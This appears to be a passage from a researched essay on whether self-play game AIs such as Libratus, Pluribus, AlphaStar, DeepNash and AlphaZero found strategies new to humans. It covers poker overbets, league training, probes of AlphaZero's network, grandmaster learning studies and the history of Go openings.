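A little arithmetic shows why such a bet can be sound. Suppose a player bets B into a pot of P while holding either an unbeatable hand or nothing. An opponent who calls risks B to win P + B. If a share q of these bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when

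q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, so q = B / (P + 2B).

When a player bets the size of the pot, up to one third of those bets can be bluffs before the opponent gains by calling. For a $10,000 bet into a $100 pot, the limit is just under one half, so a player can make enormous bets with almost as many worthless hands as strong ones. Opponents will fold if the player makes these bets only with strong hands, and call if the player bluffs too often.

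Weak players had always made huge bets, and Brown said that many top players had ignored the tactic because they associated it with bad play. He said that the professionals left the match intending to overbet more, and that the tactic has since become much more popular at high stakes. Brown is not a neutral source, but the match suggests that the strategy's success did not depend only on surprise. The professionals lost even though the organizers gave them a list at the end of each day of every hand Libratus had held, including hands an opponent would never normally see.

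Sandholm and Brown's *Science AMA Series*, an online question-and-answer session, attributes part of the program's advantage to its ability to balance ten bet sizes in a situation where people can manage only one or two. A strategy may therefore be new in practice because nobody could carry it out before, even if players already knew they ought to mix their bets.

Two years later, Pluribus extended the method to six players. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that it too started from random play and used no human data. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on a single server and cost about $144, and the program refined it by searching ahead during play. Over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths.

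Early in its self-play training, Pluribus tried limping, which means entering a hand by only matching the big blind, but it gradually stopped. Professionals already followed the conventional wisdom against limping, which makes an exception for the player in the small blind, who has already paid half the amount.

Pluribus broke another rule by donk betting far more often than professionals do. A player makes a donk bet by opening a betting round after ending the previous one with a call. The player could instead let the opponent, who showed strength by betting, act first. According to Carnegie Mellon University, players see the donk bet as a weak move, and its name comes from poker slang for a bad player. As with overbets, the move was old, but Pluribus used it where experts did not.

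The results do not show that donk betting is correct. Pluribus won with a whole strategy, and its total winnings do not show which habits earned the money. Its training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a six-player game. Professionals may avoid the bet because it gives them one more thing to balance for a small gain. Darren Elias, a professional who lost to Pluribus, explained the program's strength similarly. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that people also try to mix their strategies at random, but that doing it perfectly and consistently is a "matter of execution".

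### How the AlphaStar league worked

StarCraft II is a real-time video game in which players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy their opponent's buildings. Each player controls one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Certain kinds of army beat others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind describe how they first trained AlphaStar's network to predict each player's next action in 971,000 recorded human games. Copies of this network then became the twelve learners in a league, where they trained for 44 days against a population of opponents. The system regularly saved frozen copies of the learners as they improved, and the league grew to almost 900 players.

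The learners had different jobs.

| Learner | Number | Opponents | Return to the human-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents and the whole league's past players | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions if those are too strong | After every saved copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | The whole league's past players | After a saved copy, with a 25% chance |

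A main agent had to be able to beat every player in the league. It played 35% of its games against the current main agents, 50% against past players from anywhere in the league, and 15% against old main agents it could no longer beat and past main exploiters. If there were no opponents of the last two kinds, it played more games against the current main agents.

An exploiter only has to find a weakness. A main exploiter might learn a quick attack that the main agent handles badly. Once the exploiter beats all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or runs out of time, the system saves a copy in the league and resets the exploiter, which then looks for another weakness. The main agent keeps playing the saved copy until it learns to defend against the attack. League exploiters do the same for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

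Matchmaking favored difficult opponents. If a learner beats opponent B with probability x, the chance of playing B is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p favors hard opponents more strongly. With p = 2 and three opponents that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so about 71% of games are against the hardest opponent and 1% against the easiest. Playing every past opponent equally often would waste games on those the learner always beats, and a rare but dangerous strategy would hardly affect the learner's average result.

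The exploiters behaved as specialists, as intended. Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents.

Smaller experiments with one map and one race tested how much each part of AlphaStar's training league mattered. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. An agent trained by pure self-play against the latest agents reached 1,519, but it forgot more. Its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with around 70% when the agent also trained against past versions.

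### What AlphaStar owed to human replays

AlphaStar started from a network trained on human games. During self-play, the training procedure penalized the agent whenever its choices moved away from that network's. It also sometimes rewarded the main agents for following an opening from a human game, such as the first 20 buildings and units a player had made.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these ingredients in the same small setup.

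| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no further training | 936 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for human openings | 1,540 |

A program that never acts has a rating of 0 on this scale, and the game's "very easy" computer opponent has 418, so the agent barely learned to play without human games. Self-play after imitation added only 84 points when the agent was free to drift away from human play, and keeping it close to human play added another 520. Human games therefore gave the agent a starting point and also guided its exploration throughout training.

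Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would need to make thousands of correct decisions to get from that first attempt to a competent air force. In a second post that year, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind wrote that the program had "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

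The experiment was much smaller than the full league, so it can't rule out that a longer run would have found strategies without human data. The test opponents also descended from human play, so an agent trained without human data faced an unfamiliar style. But a rating below the "very easy" opponent is too low for either point to explain much of the gap. The league's design reinforces the human influence, because every main exploiter is reset to the human-trained network before its next search.

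Later work relied even more openly on the variety in human play. *TStarBot-X* (2020) trained copies of a human-imitating StarCraft network on separate sets of replays, each featuring particular units or strategies. These copies then provided the league's different specialists.

### What professionals saw in AlphaStar's games

In December 2018, an early AlphaStar that played only Protoss beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. TLO normally played a different race. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, describes how strategies in the league of agents changed over 14 days. Early on, the agents favored risky quick attacks, such as building gun turrets next to the enemy's base. As opponents learned to counter these attacks, the agents replaced them with strategies such as making more workers than a base normally has, or sacrificing two Oracles,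 which are flying units, to disrupt the enemy's economy.

Players had long known the turret attack, and DeepMind compares the sequence of strategies to the way human players replaced one favorite strategy with another over the years. The extra workers and the sacrificed Oracles are more likely to be new, but the announcement lists them as examples of what the league found and does not trace their history.

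The StarCraft II professional TLO said that AlphaStar had shown "strategies I hadn't thought of before" and had turned well-known strategies on their heads. MaNa, another professional, was struck by how human its play looked. After the full version reached the top human league in October 2019, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said it made you question how much of the game's possibilities professionals had explored. MaNa could still see weaknesses.

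All three had advised DeepMind, and TLO was a co-author of the paper, so they were not independent judges. TLO and MaNa also made their first comments after each had lost 5–0, and the result of a game affects whether an odd plan looks creative or careless. The surprise at AlphaGo's move 37 is better evidence in this respect because it came before anyone knew who would win. The posts record what the professionals thought of AlphaStar, but not whether they changed how they played.

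The January version's speed and view of the map also make it harder to credit its wins to strategy. It averaged about 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, but DeepMind later clarified that its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. It also saw the details of all visible units on the map, while people have to move the camera. DeepMind trained another version with a camera, found it almost as strong in internal tests, and concluded that the wins came from better decisions. MaNa then beat a prototype of the camera version, which had trained for only seven days.

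The October version had to view the map through a camera and could make at most 22 actions in five seconds. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the official server, and TLO judged its control excellent but within human reach. In the internal tests, allowing more actions made the agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents spent their training refining control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. Speed can be mistaken for strategy, and if their explanation is right, it can also remove an agent's need to find one.

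### Dota 2 and the problem of reflexes

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, fight along three paths, or lanes, towards each other's base. OpenAI Five learned it by self-play without human games, and its designers wrote rewards by hand for more than just winning. In 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it played a simplified version with a limited choice of heroes, that fixed rules controlled some of its decisions, and that it didn't have to view the game through a camera.

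OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the program reported that it often gave up the lane easiest for its own team to defend in order to take over the opponents' equivalent lane. Professional teams had adopted the same tactic a few years earlier, so this was a rediscovery. The program also let its support heroes, who normally leave most of the gold to their teammates, collect a lot of it early on. This departed from usual practice and helped the team attack sooner.

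Attacking early suits a team with perfect coordination and quick reactions, so it might not work as well for people. According to Fortune (2019), a program with superhuman control can win StarCraft or Dota without especially innovative strategies. Reflexes don't help in poker, so a program has to win through its betting.

In the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm note that players also found ways to beat the Dota and StarCraft systems after gaining more experience against them. They suggest that the training methods, unlike those for two-player poker, did not guarantee an equilibrium. AlphaStar's October games don't show whether experience helps players beat it, because it played under anonymous accounts and its opponents had little chance to study it.

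### Diplomacy without words

Diplomacy is a board game in which players control European powers before the First World War, form alliances and reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's program Diplodocus (2022) played a version that forbids talking. Unlike the poker programs, it started with substantial knowledge of human play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, described Diplodocus's strategies to Dharna and colleagues in unusual detail.

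People play Germany mainly with armies, but Diplodocus built fleets to attack Scandinavia and left its border with France thinly defended. This worked because most French players didn't see a naval Germany as a threat and left it alone. As England, Diplodocus once abandoned its whole homeland and so couldn't build new units, but it fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra changed his play in response. Under attack, he now heads for regions that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia, before protecting his home territory, which he found generally effective. He suspects that copying the full German opening would raise his average result, but he still refuses to do it because it can ruin a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues see a general pattern here, in which training rewards the best average result while people often give more weight to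 avoiding disasters. Experts may therefore have known of a strategy and rejected it because their goal was slightly different.

### Stratego

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange their pieces, then try to capture each other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so players have to work out the ranks of their opponent's pieces. The game has about 10^535 possible states, according to Zhang and colleagues, and many moves separate a decision from its result.

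DeepMind's DeepNash learned to approximate a Nash equilibrium in Stratego through self-play. It did not use search, as AlphaGo did. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that each board position is compatible with too many hidden arrangements of pieces for existing search methods to handle. DeepNash's training method adjusts the game's rewards so that learning converges instead of cycling, then repeats the process from the new strategy. DeepNash ranked third among human experts on Gravon, an online Stratego platform.

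DeepNash's developers published an example from Stratego in which it chased a strong piece with a weak hidden one. The human opponent thought the weak piece was the most powerful one in the game, which a spy can capture, and lost a spy trying to trap it. The example shows that a program can learn deception without human games, but the strategy isn't new, because people bluff in Stratego the same way.

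Programs have since become much stronger. In late 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a Stratego program far above the level of the best humans. It combined self-play with search during the game, and its training cost a few thousand dollars. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a simpler real-time strategy game that also has hidden information. The program was trained with plain self-play and a reward only for winning. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

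Scores like these measure strength far better than an expert's impression, but they do not describe any strategy. To find out whether the new Stratego programs play in ways people never have, strong players would have to study the programs' games, as Robertie and Woolsey did for backgammon, and compare what they find with the games people have already played.

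## AlphaZero's chess compared with human chess

Records of human chess games go back more than five centuries, and researchers can save copies of AlphaZero's network at any point in its training. This lets them compare how the self-taught program's play developed with how human play did. They have used the comparison to study whether AlphaZero learned ideas that people already had and whether it uses any that people lack.

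Players name each square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8. "1.e4" means White's first move puts a pawn on e4, near the middle of the board. Players also have terms for judging positions. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen. Mobility is how freely the pieces can move, and king safety is how hard it is to attack the king.

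### Human concepts inside the network

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) tested whether this vocabulary matches anything inside the network. Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

The main part of AlphaZero's network is a stack of 20 layers, each of which turns a position into 16,384 numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a human concept from the activations of one layer:

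estimate = w · z + b.

Here z stands for the activations, w for a weight on each activation and b for a constant. The researchers fit w and b to positions where they know the right answer, without changing the network. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, 0 and 5, and the probe for material had weights 0.4, 0 and 0.2 and a constant of −1. The estimate would be 0.8 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.8, meaning that the player to move is ahead by a little less than a pawn.

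The probe has to be simple, because a complicated one could itself compute the concept from the positions of the pieces, and its success would not show that the network represents the concept. McGrath and colleagues also penalized probes that relied on many activations.

Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for such things as material and king safety. The team added 116 of its own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. It trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested most probes on another 30,000. For a numerical concept, the score is 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average and 1 if its predictions are perfect. The team repeated this for every layer of many copies of the network saved during training, to find out when and in which layer each concept became readable.

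Most concepts were hard for probes to read until about step 32,000 of a million training steps, and then became much easier. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that the score for Stockfish's overall evaluation passed 0.75 by step 64,000. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks at least one move ahead even without search. The probes did poorly on the raw board and on untrained networks, which suggests that the information came from training.

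A network may contain a concept without using it, so McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from six Stockfish concepts. Material and space (control of territory) began to matter by training step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility became significant after step 8,000 and important from about 32,000. In a separate calculation from piece counts alone, the relative values of the pieces settled close to those beginners learn. AlphaZero rediscovered these ideas without ever seeing a human game.

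Kramnik provided a partly independent check by reading games between saved copies of the program before seeing the other results. He thought the copy from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the copy from step 32,000. He judged the step-64,000 copy better at recognizing when a king was in danger, and the step-128,000 copy better still at judging which attacks would succeed. This order agrees with the probe results.

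### What a probe can miss

A successful probe shows only that the network's activations vary with a concept. The activations may instead encode something else that usually accompanies it. Since a person has to define each concept in advance, probes can detect known concepts that the network has rediscovered but not new ones.

A probe that fails to find a concept also doesn't show that the network never used it. In the trained network, Stockfish's measures of material and threats were easiest to read in the early layers and harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers had used the information and dropped it, or stored it in a more complicated form. When the team split the activations into recurring patterns without using human concepts, it could explain some of them, such as a count of the enemy pieces able to reach each square, but not most of those in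 the later layers.

Some of the differences come from how the programs are built rather than from ideas about chess. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong, it was too favorable to White in 12, and in all of those Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish has separate code that follows such captures to the end, so its formula can ignore them, while AlphaZero's network has to account for them.

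Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar fading in a network that plays at grandmaster level without search and did not learn by self-play. They tested six concepts, such as the knight outpost, an advanced square where enemy pawns can't easily chase a knight away. Their probes reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65% by layer 15 of 18. On Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, their best method's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points.

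Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". But the last layers are used to choose a move, which may not require a label like "outpost" to be kept in a form that a simple probe can read. The Chess960 test also had only 40 positions per concept. The result justifies looking for unfamiliar ideas in the later layers but does not show that they exist.

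### Two histories of the first move

White has 20 legal first moves. To compare how widely AlphaZero and people spread their choices, McGrath and colleagues used entropy, a measure of variety. If pᵢ is the share of games that start with move i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A player who always makes the same move has an entropy of 0. Choosing evenly between two moves gives 1 bit, and choosing evenly among four gives 2 bits. Choosing one move 94% of the time and another 6% of the time gives only about 0.33 bits, because the next move is easy to predict.

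| | Entropy at the start | Entropy at the end | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, over a million training steps | 4.32 bits | 2.86 bits | from 20 to about 7 |
| Recorded human games, from 1400–1800 to the late twentieth century | 0.33 bits | 1.87 bits | from about 1.3 to about 3.7 |

AlphaZero started by giving every first move about the same probability and then narrowed its choices, while human players at first overwhelmingly preferred 1.e4 and gradually took up other moves, especially 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3.

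Part of this contrast comes from gaps in the human records. The figure for 1400 to 1800 rests on only 135 games, most of them probably by good players, and it leaves out all the beginners who must have tried odd first moves. AlphaZero's data include its own beginner games. The human measure also pools many players, while AlphaZero's is the network's move probabilities before any search. The network learned from games with deliberate randomness, so every move keeps some probability. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the finished program plays twice as many openings as grandmasters do.

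AlphaZero's play developed differently from human chess but arrived at familiar moves. Between training steps 25,000 and 60,000, it quickly came to favor 1.d4 and 1.e4. Over the same period, the combined probability of Black's four classic pawn replies to 1.e4 (c5, c6, e5 and e6) rose from 20% to 80%.

The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, shows how much AlphaZero's play depends on the training run. After the opening's first five moves, Black usually either pushes a pawn to a6 or brings out a knight to f6, the Berlin defense. Players long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it at the top level and it became fashionable. McGrath and colleagues give the probability of each reply in four runs that differed only in their random start.

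| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Two runs settled firmly on the move that took people a long time to appreciate, and two settled on the traditional one. Kramnik and his co-authors take the split as support for the modern view that the two moves are about equally good. Someone who trained AlphaZero only once would therefore have seen a strong preference that was largely due to chance.

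### Extracting a concept nobody has named

Researchers use probes to look for human concepts in a network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead started with AlphaZero's choices, looked for a pattern in the activations that would explain them, and then checked whether the pattern was useful and whether it appeared in human games.

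The study began with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two strong versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The difference between these versions comes from something the program learned late in training, so it is unlikely to be basic chess knowledge.

In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it examined and rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the preference, and that a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, can represent it. The weights must satisfy

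v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ are the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. From all the lists that fit, the method picks the one whose weights, ignoring their signs, add up to the least. This leaves most weights at zero and strips out irrelevant information.

For example, a layer with three activations might have the values (1, 4, 2) and then (2, 5, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1, 2) and then (3, 2, 2) along the rejected line. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the preferred line scores of 4 and 5 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 2, so the middle activation alone can account for the choice. All-zero weights would meet the condition trivially, so useful weights must score the preferred line strictly higher. If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

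The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* tests the method on concepts that people had already labeled, and reports that pushing the network's activations towards one of these concepts could help AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme. This is stronger evidence than a probe offers, because changing the activations changed the program's play.

### The tests for usefulness and novelty

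The method produces many candidates, and some describe only a single position. To test whether a candidate is useful, Schut and colleagues collected other positions, which they call prototypes, where the same weights separate the preferred line from the rejected one. They then took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest.

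A copy trained on prototypes improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The novelty test compared 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games with the same number from AlphaZero's. The team ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered, as a rough measure of how many concepts were present. In layer 19, the human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269, about 5% more. The raw positions covered nearly the same number of directions in both sets, 730 for the human games and 728 for AlphaZero's.

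The team then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions of each set. The novelty score is

(error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions).

If the best reconstruction from human games has an error of 16 and the best from AlphaZero's games has an error of 9, the score is 7. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions k tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after both tests.

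The score is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. Both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network, so the test measures how AlphaZero represents the positions that people reach, not how people think about them. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in grandmaster games. The candidate concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which makes them easier to reconstruct from those games than from human ones. The test can remove concepts that human games clearly contain, but it cannot replace a search of game records.

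### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best players. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

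The results are anonymous, so the numbers in the table do not follow the order of the names above.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If the lessons had no effect and results were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but calculating the standard error directly from those counts gives at least 0.3. The gain is probably real but much less certain than the published standard error implies.

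The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The copies of AlphaZero had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had none. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance. Players who had just seen a dozen strange solutions may have started looking for strange moves in general, without learning a particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this strong are less prone to it. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The team calls the study a proof of concept.

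Outsiders cannot easily repeat the study because DeepMind keeps AlphaZero's code and games private. DeepMind has published the puzzles but withholds the players' individual answers to protect their privacy.

### New ideas or new combinations?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the obvious move, bringing White's bishop to e3, where it helps control the center. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which tempts Black to chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then moves the bishop to e3 anyway. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king slightly exposed. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points of material for 6, and go on developing the other pieces. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing.

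Players have long used bishops to provoke weak pawn moves, and they have sacrificed queens, usually for an immediate gain. The queen sacrifice here is unusual because it is slow and depends on one small pawn move. In another puzzle on the same concept, White opens up the board by pushing a pawn in front of its own king, a move a grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

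Schut and colleagues say the concepts they found often combine and apply known ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. This fits Boden's category of combination better than transformation. They suggest that the rules people learn, such as "control the center" and "get the king to safety", limit which ideas people consider in a given position. AlphaZero learned without such rules, gives less weight to material, and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

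Some of the differences may reflect goals rather than knowledge. AlphaZero trains against an opponent as strong as itself and gets no reward for winning quickly. Grandmasters often simplify the game when they are ahead, to save energy and avoid mistakes, and may complicate a level position in the hope that the opponent will go wrong. A grandmaster could therefore know the move AlphaZero would play and still have good reason to choose a different one.

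It is hard to tell whether a concept is new when nobody can name it. Schut and colleagues point out that any description will sound like existing ideas, because the words already refer to those ideas. They describe the bishop concept in terms of gaining space and recapturing pieces, but admit that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. This makes it hard to distinguish one unfamiliar idea from several familiar ones that happen to share a set of weights.

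Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, test such descriptions by checking whether the idea used to explain a chess move also applies to new positions. Leading language models did poorly and often described only surface features of the board. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, looks for properties that appear in the play after one move but not after another. It nearly tripled the models' average score and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi. A good score shows that a description generalizes, but every strong player could already know the idea.

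### What a single run misses

The split over the Ruy Lopez shows that separate runs can prefer different moves of about equal merit. Runs can also differ in which problems they can solve. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Diversifying AI*, using puzzles that people had designed or collected to defeat chess programs. In a famous one by the mathematician Roger Penrose, Black has far stronger pieces, but they are so badly placed that White can draw by moving the king around on the white squares. Chess programs evaluated the position as winning for Black.

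A fairly small version of AlphaZero solved 3.64% of a set of such positions and 11.76% of a set of other hard puzzles. When the team let it start its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 96.23% and 76.47%. The algorithm could learn these ideas, which people already knew, but ordinary self-play had almost never led it to positions that required them.

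Zahavy and colleagues then trained a team of ten players inside one network, with an extra input to say which player was moving. One player earned rewards only for results. The other nine also earned a reward for putting their pieces in different places, on average, from the most similar teammate. The size of this reward depended on

1 − (d/ℓ)³,

where d is the distance from that teammate's average piece placement and ℓ is a target distance. At half the target, the factor is 0.875, so the player has a strong reason to move away. At the target it is zero, and beyond the target it turns negative and pulls the player back. The players therefore differ without becoming so eccentric that they play badly.

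The team of ten played the same total number of training games as a single AlphaZero. On 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, the team solved 15.79% more than its strongest member did alone, counting a puzzle as solved if any player solved it. Scoring this way requires already knowing the answers. When the program had to choose among the players' suggestions itself, the gain was 9.16%. In games against AlphaZero, the strongest player was about 30 Elo points better. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening raised the lead to about 50 points, a score of roughly 57%.

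More attempts alone did not explain these gains. In one test, a smaller team of different players solved more puzzles than its best player did with the same number of tries. The clearest evidence that one training run misses what another finds comes from ordinary AlphaZero. The researchers trained it three times from different random starts and counted a puzzle as solved if any copy solved it. Together, the three copies scored well above a single copy on all five sets of puzzles.

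Allison Liemhetcharat, a computer scientist who was not on the team, explained in Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With 'Artificial Brainstorming'* that with several agents, a puzzle is more likely to be covered by at least one agent's training. She doubted that this would fully solve the problem of coping with unfamiliar positions, and Zahavy thought there was still room to find different solutions.

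Variety among the players did not necessarily mean novelty. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when they searched as long as they had in training, and 1.65 when they searched much longer. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that there may be less room for variety at higher levels of play, as in the spinning-top picture, or that the players' differences may be tuned to the shorter search. In eight popular openings where people tend to choose different moves, every move the ten players chose was one that grandmasters already play, although a few were rare.

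## How human Go changed before and after superhuman programs

Go players have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers can measure how strategy changed when people learned only from one another. Openings gained and lost popularity long before any program played well. Researchers can't easily judge how much AlphaGo changed Go without knowing how much the game usually changes in a few years.

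### Openings before the programs

A game of Go usually begins in the corners. Players name a corner point by its distance from the two nearest edges, so the 3-4 point is on the third line from one edge and the fourth line from the other. A stone on the 3-3 point secures the corner at once, while one on the 4-4 point leaves the corner open but has more influence over the sides and the middle.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers games going back to seventeenth-century China, where the rules required the first four stones to be placed on the 4-4 points. Japanese players had dropped this rule, and for hundreds of years Black opened most of their games on a 3-4 point.

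In the early 1930s, two young professionals in Japan, Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, led a movement that Go historians call the New Openings. In a game against the master Honinbo Shusai that began in October 1933, Go Seigen put the first stone on the 3-3 point. Many other openings appeared at about this time, and nobody knew how good they were. By the early 1990s, professionals had abandoned nearly all of them.

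A rule change also affected which openings were good. In older games, White received no komi, the points that make up for moving second, so Black could play safely and win by a small margin, while White had to take risks. Players experimented with komi in the 1920s and 1930s, and it became standard in the early 1950s. It started at 4.5 points and later rose to 5.5, then 6.5. *PGD* (Gao, 2022) presents a dataset of 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021 and compares how often Black won under each komi with KataGo's estimates.

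| Komi | Games | Black's actual win rate | KataGo's estimate for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1,123 | 55.5% | 64% |
| 5.5 | 21,980 | 53.2% | 56% |
| 6.5 | 46,952 | 50.4% | 48% |
| 7.5 | 26,819 | 46.9% | 39% |

The actual win rates are closer to 50%, probably because people's later mistakes often outweigh a small advantage at the start. Three points of komi are still enough to change which side is ahead. An opening that disappeared in the 1950s may have been a good choice under the old rule, so a low rating from a program trained with a komi of 7.5 doesn't mean earlier players misunderstood the game.

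Corner sequences can stay in use after the openings around them have changed. Beheim compares a game from 1916 with one from 2017. Both start with the same three moves and then diverge, but the same five-move sequence later appears in the same corner, starting at move 8 in the 1916 game and move 10 in the 2017 game.

Other moves disappear suddenly. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, professionals increasingly played an eighth move in the middle of the top side, and it had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen criticised it as worse than the alternatives, and it soon vanished from professional play. Beheim sees this as prestige bias, the tendency to follow the most admired players. Go Seigen may have been right, but players had no clear reason to drop the move based on its results.

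### Four centuries of first moves

Beheim measured these changes in 118,348 games that people played between 1600 and 2024. The games come from GoGoD, a database that Go historians maintain. Beheim recorded only Black's first move and White's reply, and treated openings as the same if rotating or reflecting the board made them match.

Two moves may seem too few, so Beheim also compared the first 50 moves of 6,000 games. The difference between two games was the smallest number of moves to add, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. For example, A-B-C-D becomes A-C-D-E in two changes, by deleting B and adding E. On a map that put similar games close together, games clustered largely by their first two or three moves.

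Players used only 256 different openings in the four centuries, and the eight most common account for 90% of the games. Beheim measured diversity by converting entropy into an equivalent number of equally popular openings, as in the comparison of first moves in chess. If one of four openings accounts for 70% of games and the others for 10% each, the diversity is about 2.6.

A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the popularity of openings in one period with their popularity in the period before. Measured in bits, it ranges from 0 if nothing has changed to 1 if the two periods share no openings. If two openings go from 50% each to 80% and 20%, it is about 0.07. Because the database has many more recent games than old ones, Beheim calculated both measures on repeated random samples of 100 games.

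Diversity rose sharply in the early twentieth century, fell after the Second World War, and rose again to a peak in the early 1980s. Around 1985, an opening in which both players take 4-4 points in neighboring corners quickly became popular and displaced many rarer ones. Diversity then fell to a low in 1996 and a lower one in 2012. AlphaGo didn't beat Lee Sedol until 2016, so programs that could beat professionals can't have caused this decline.

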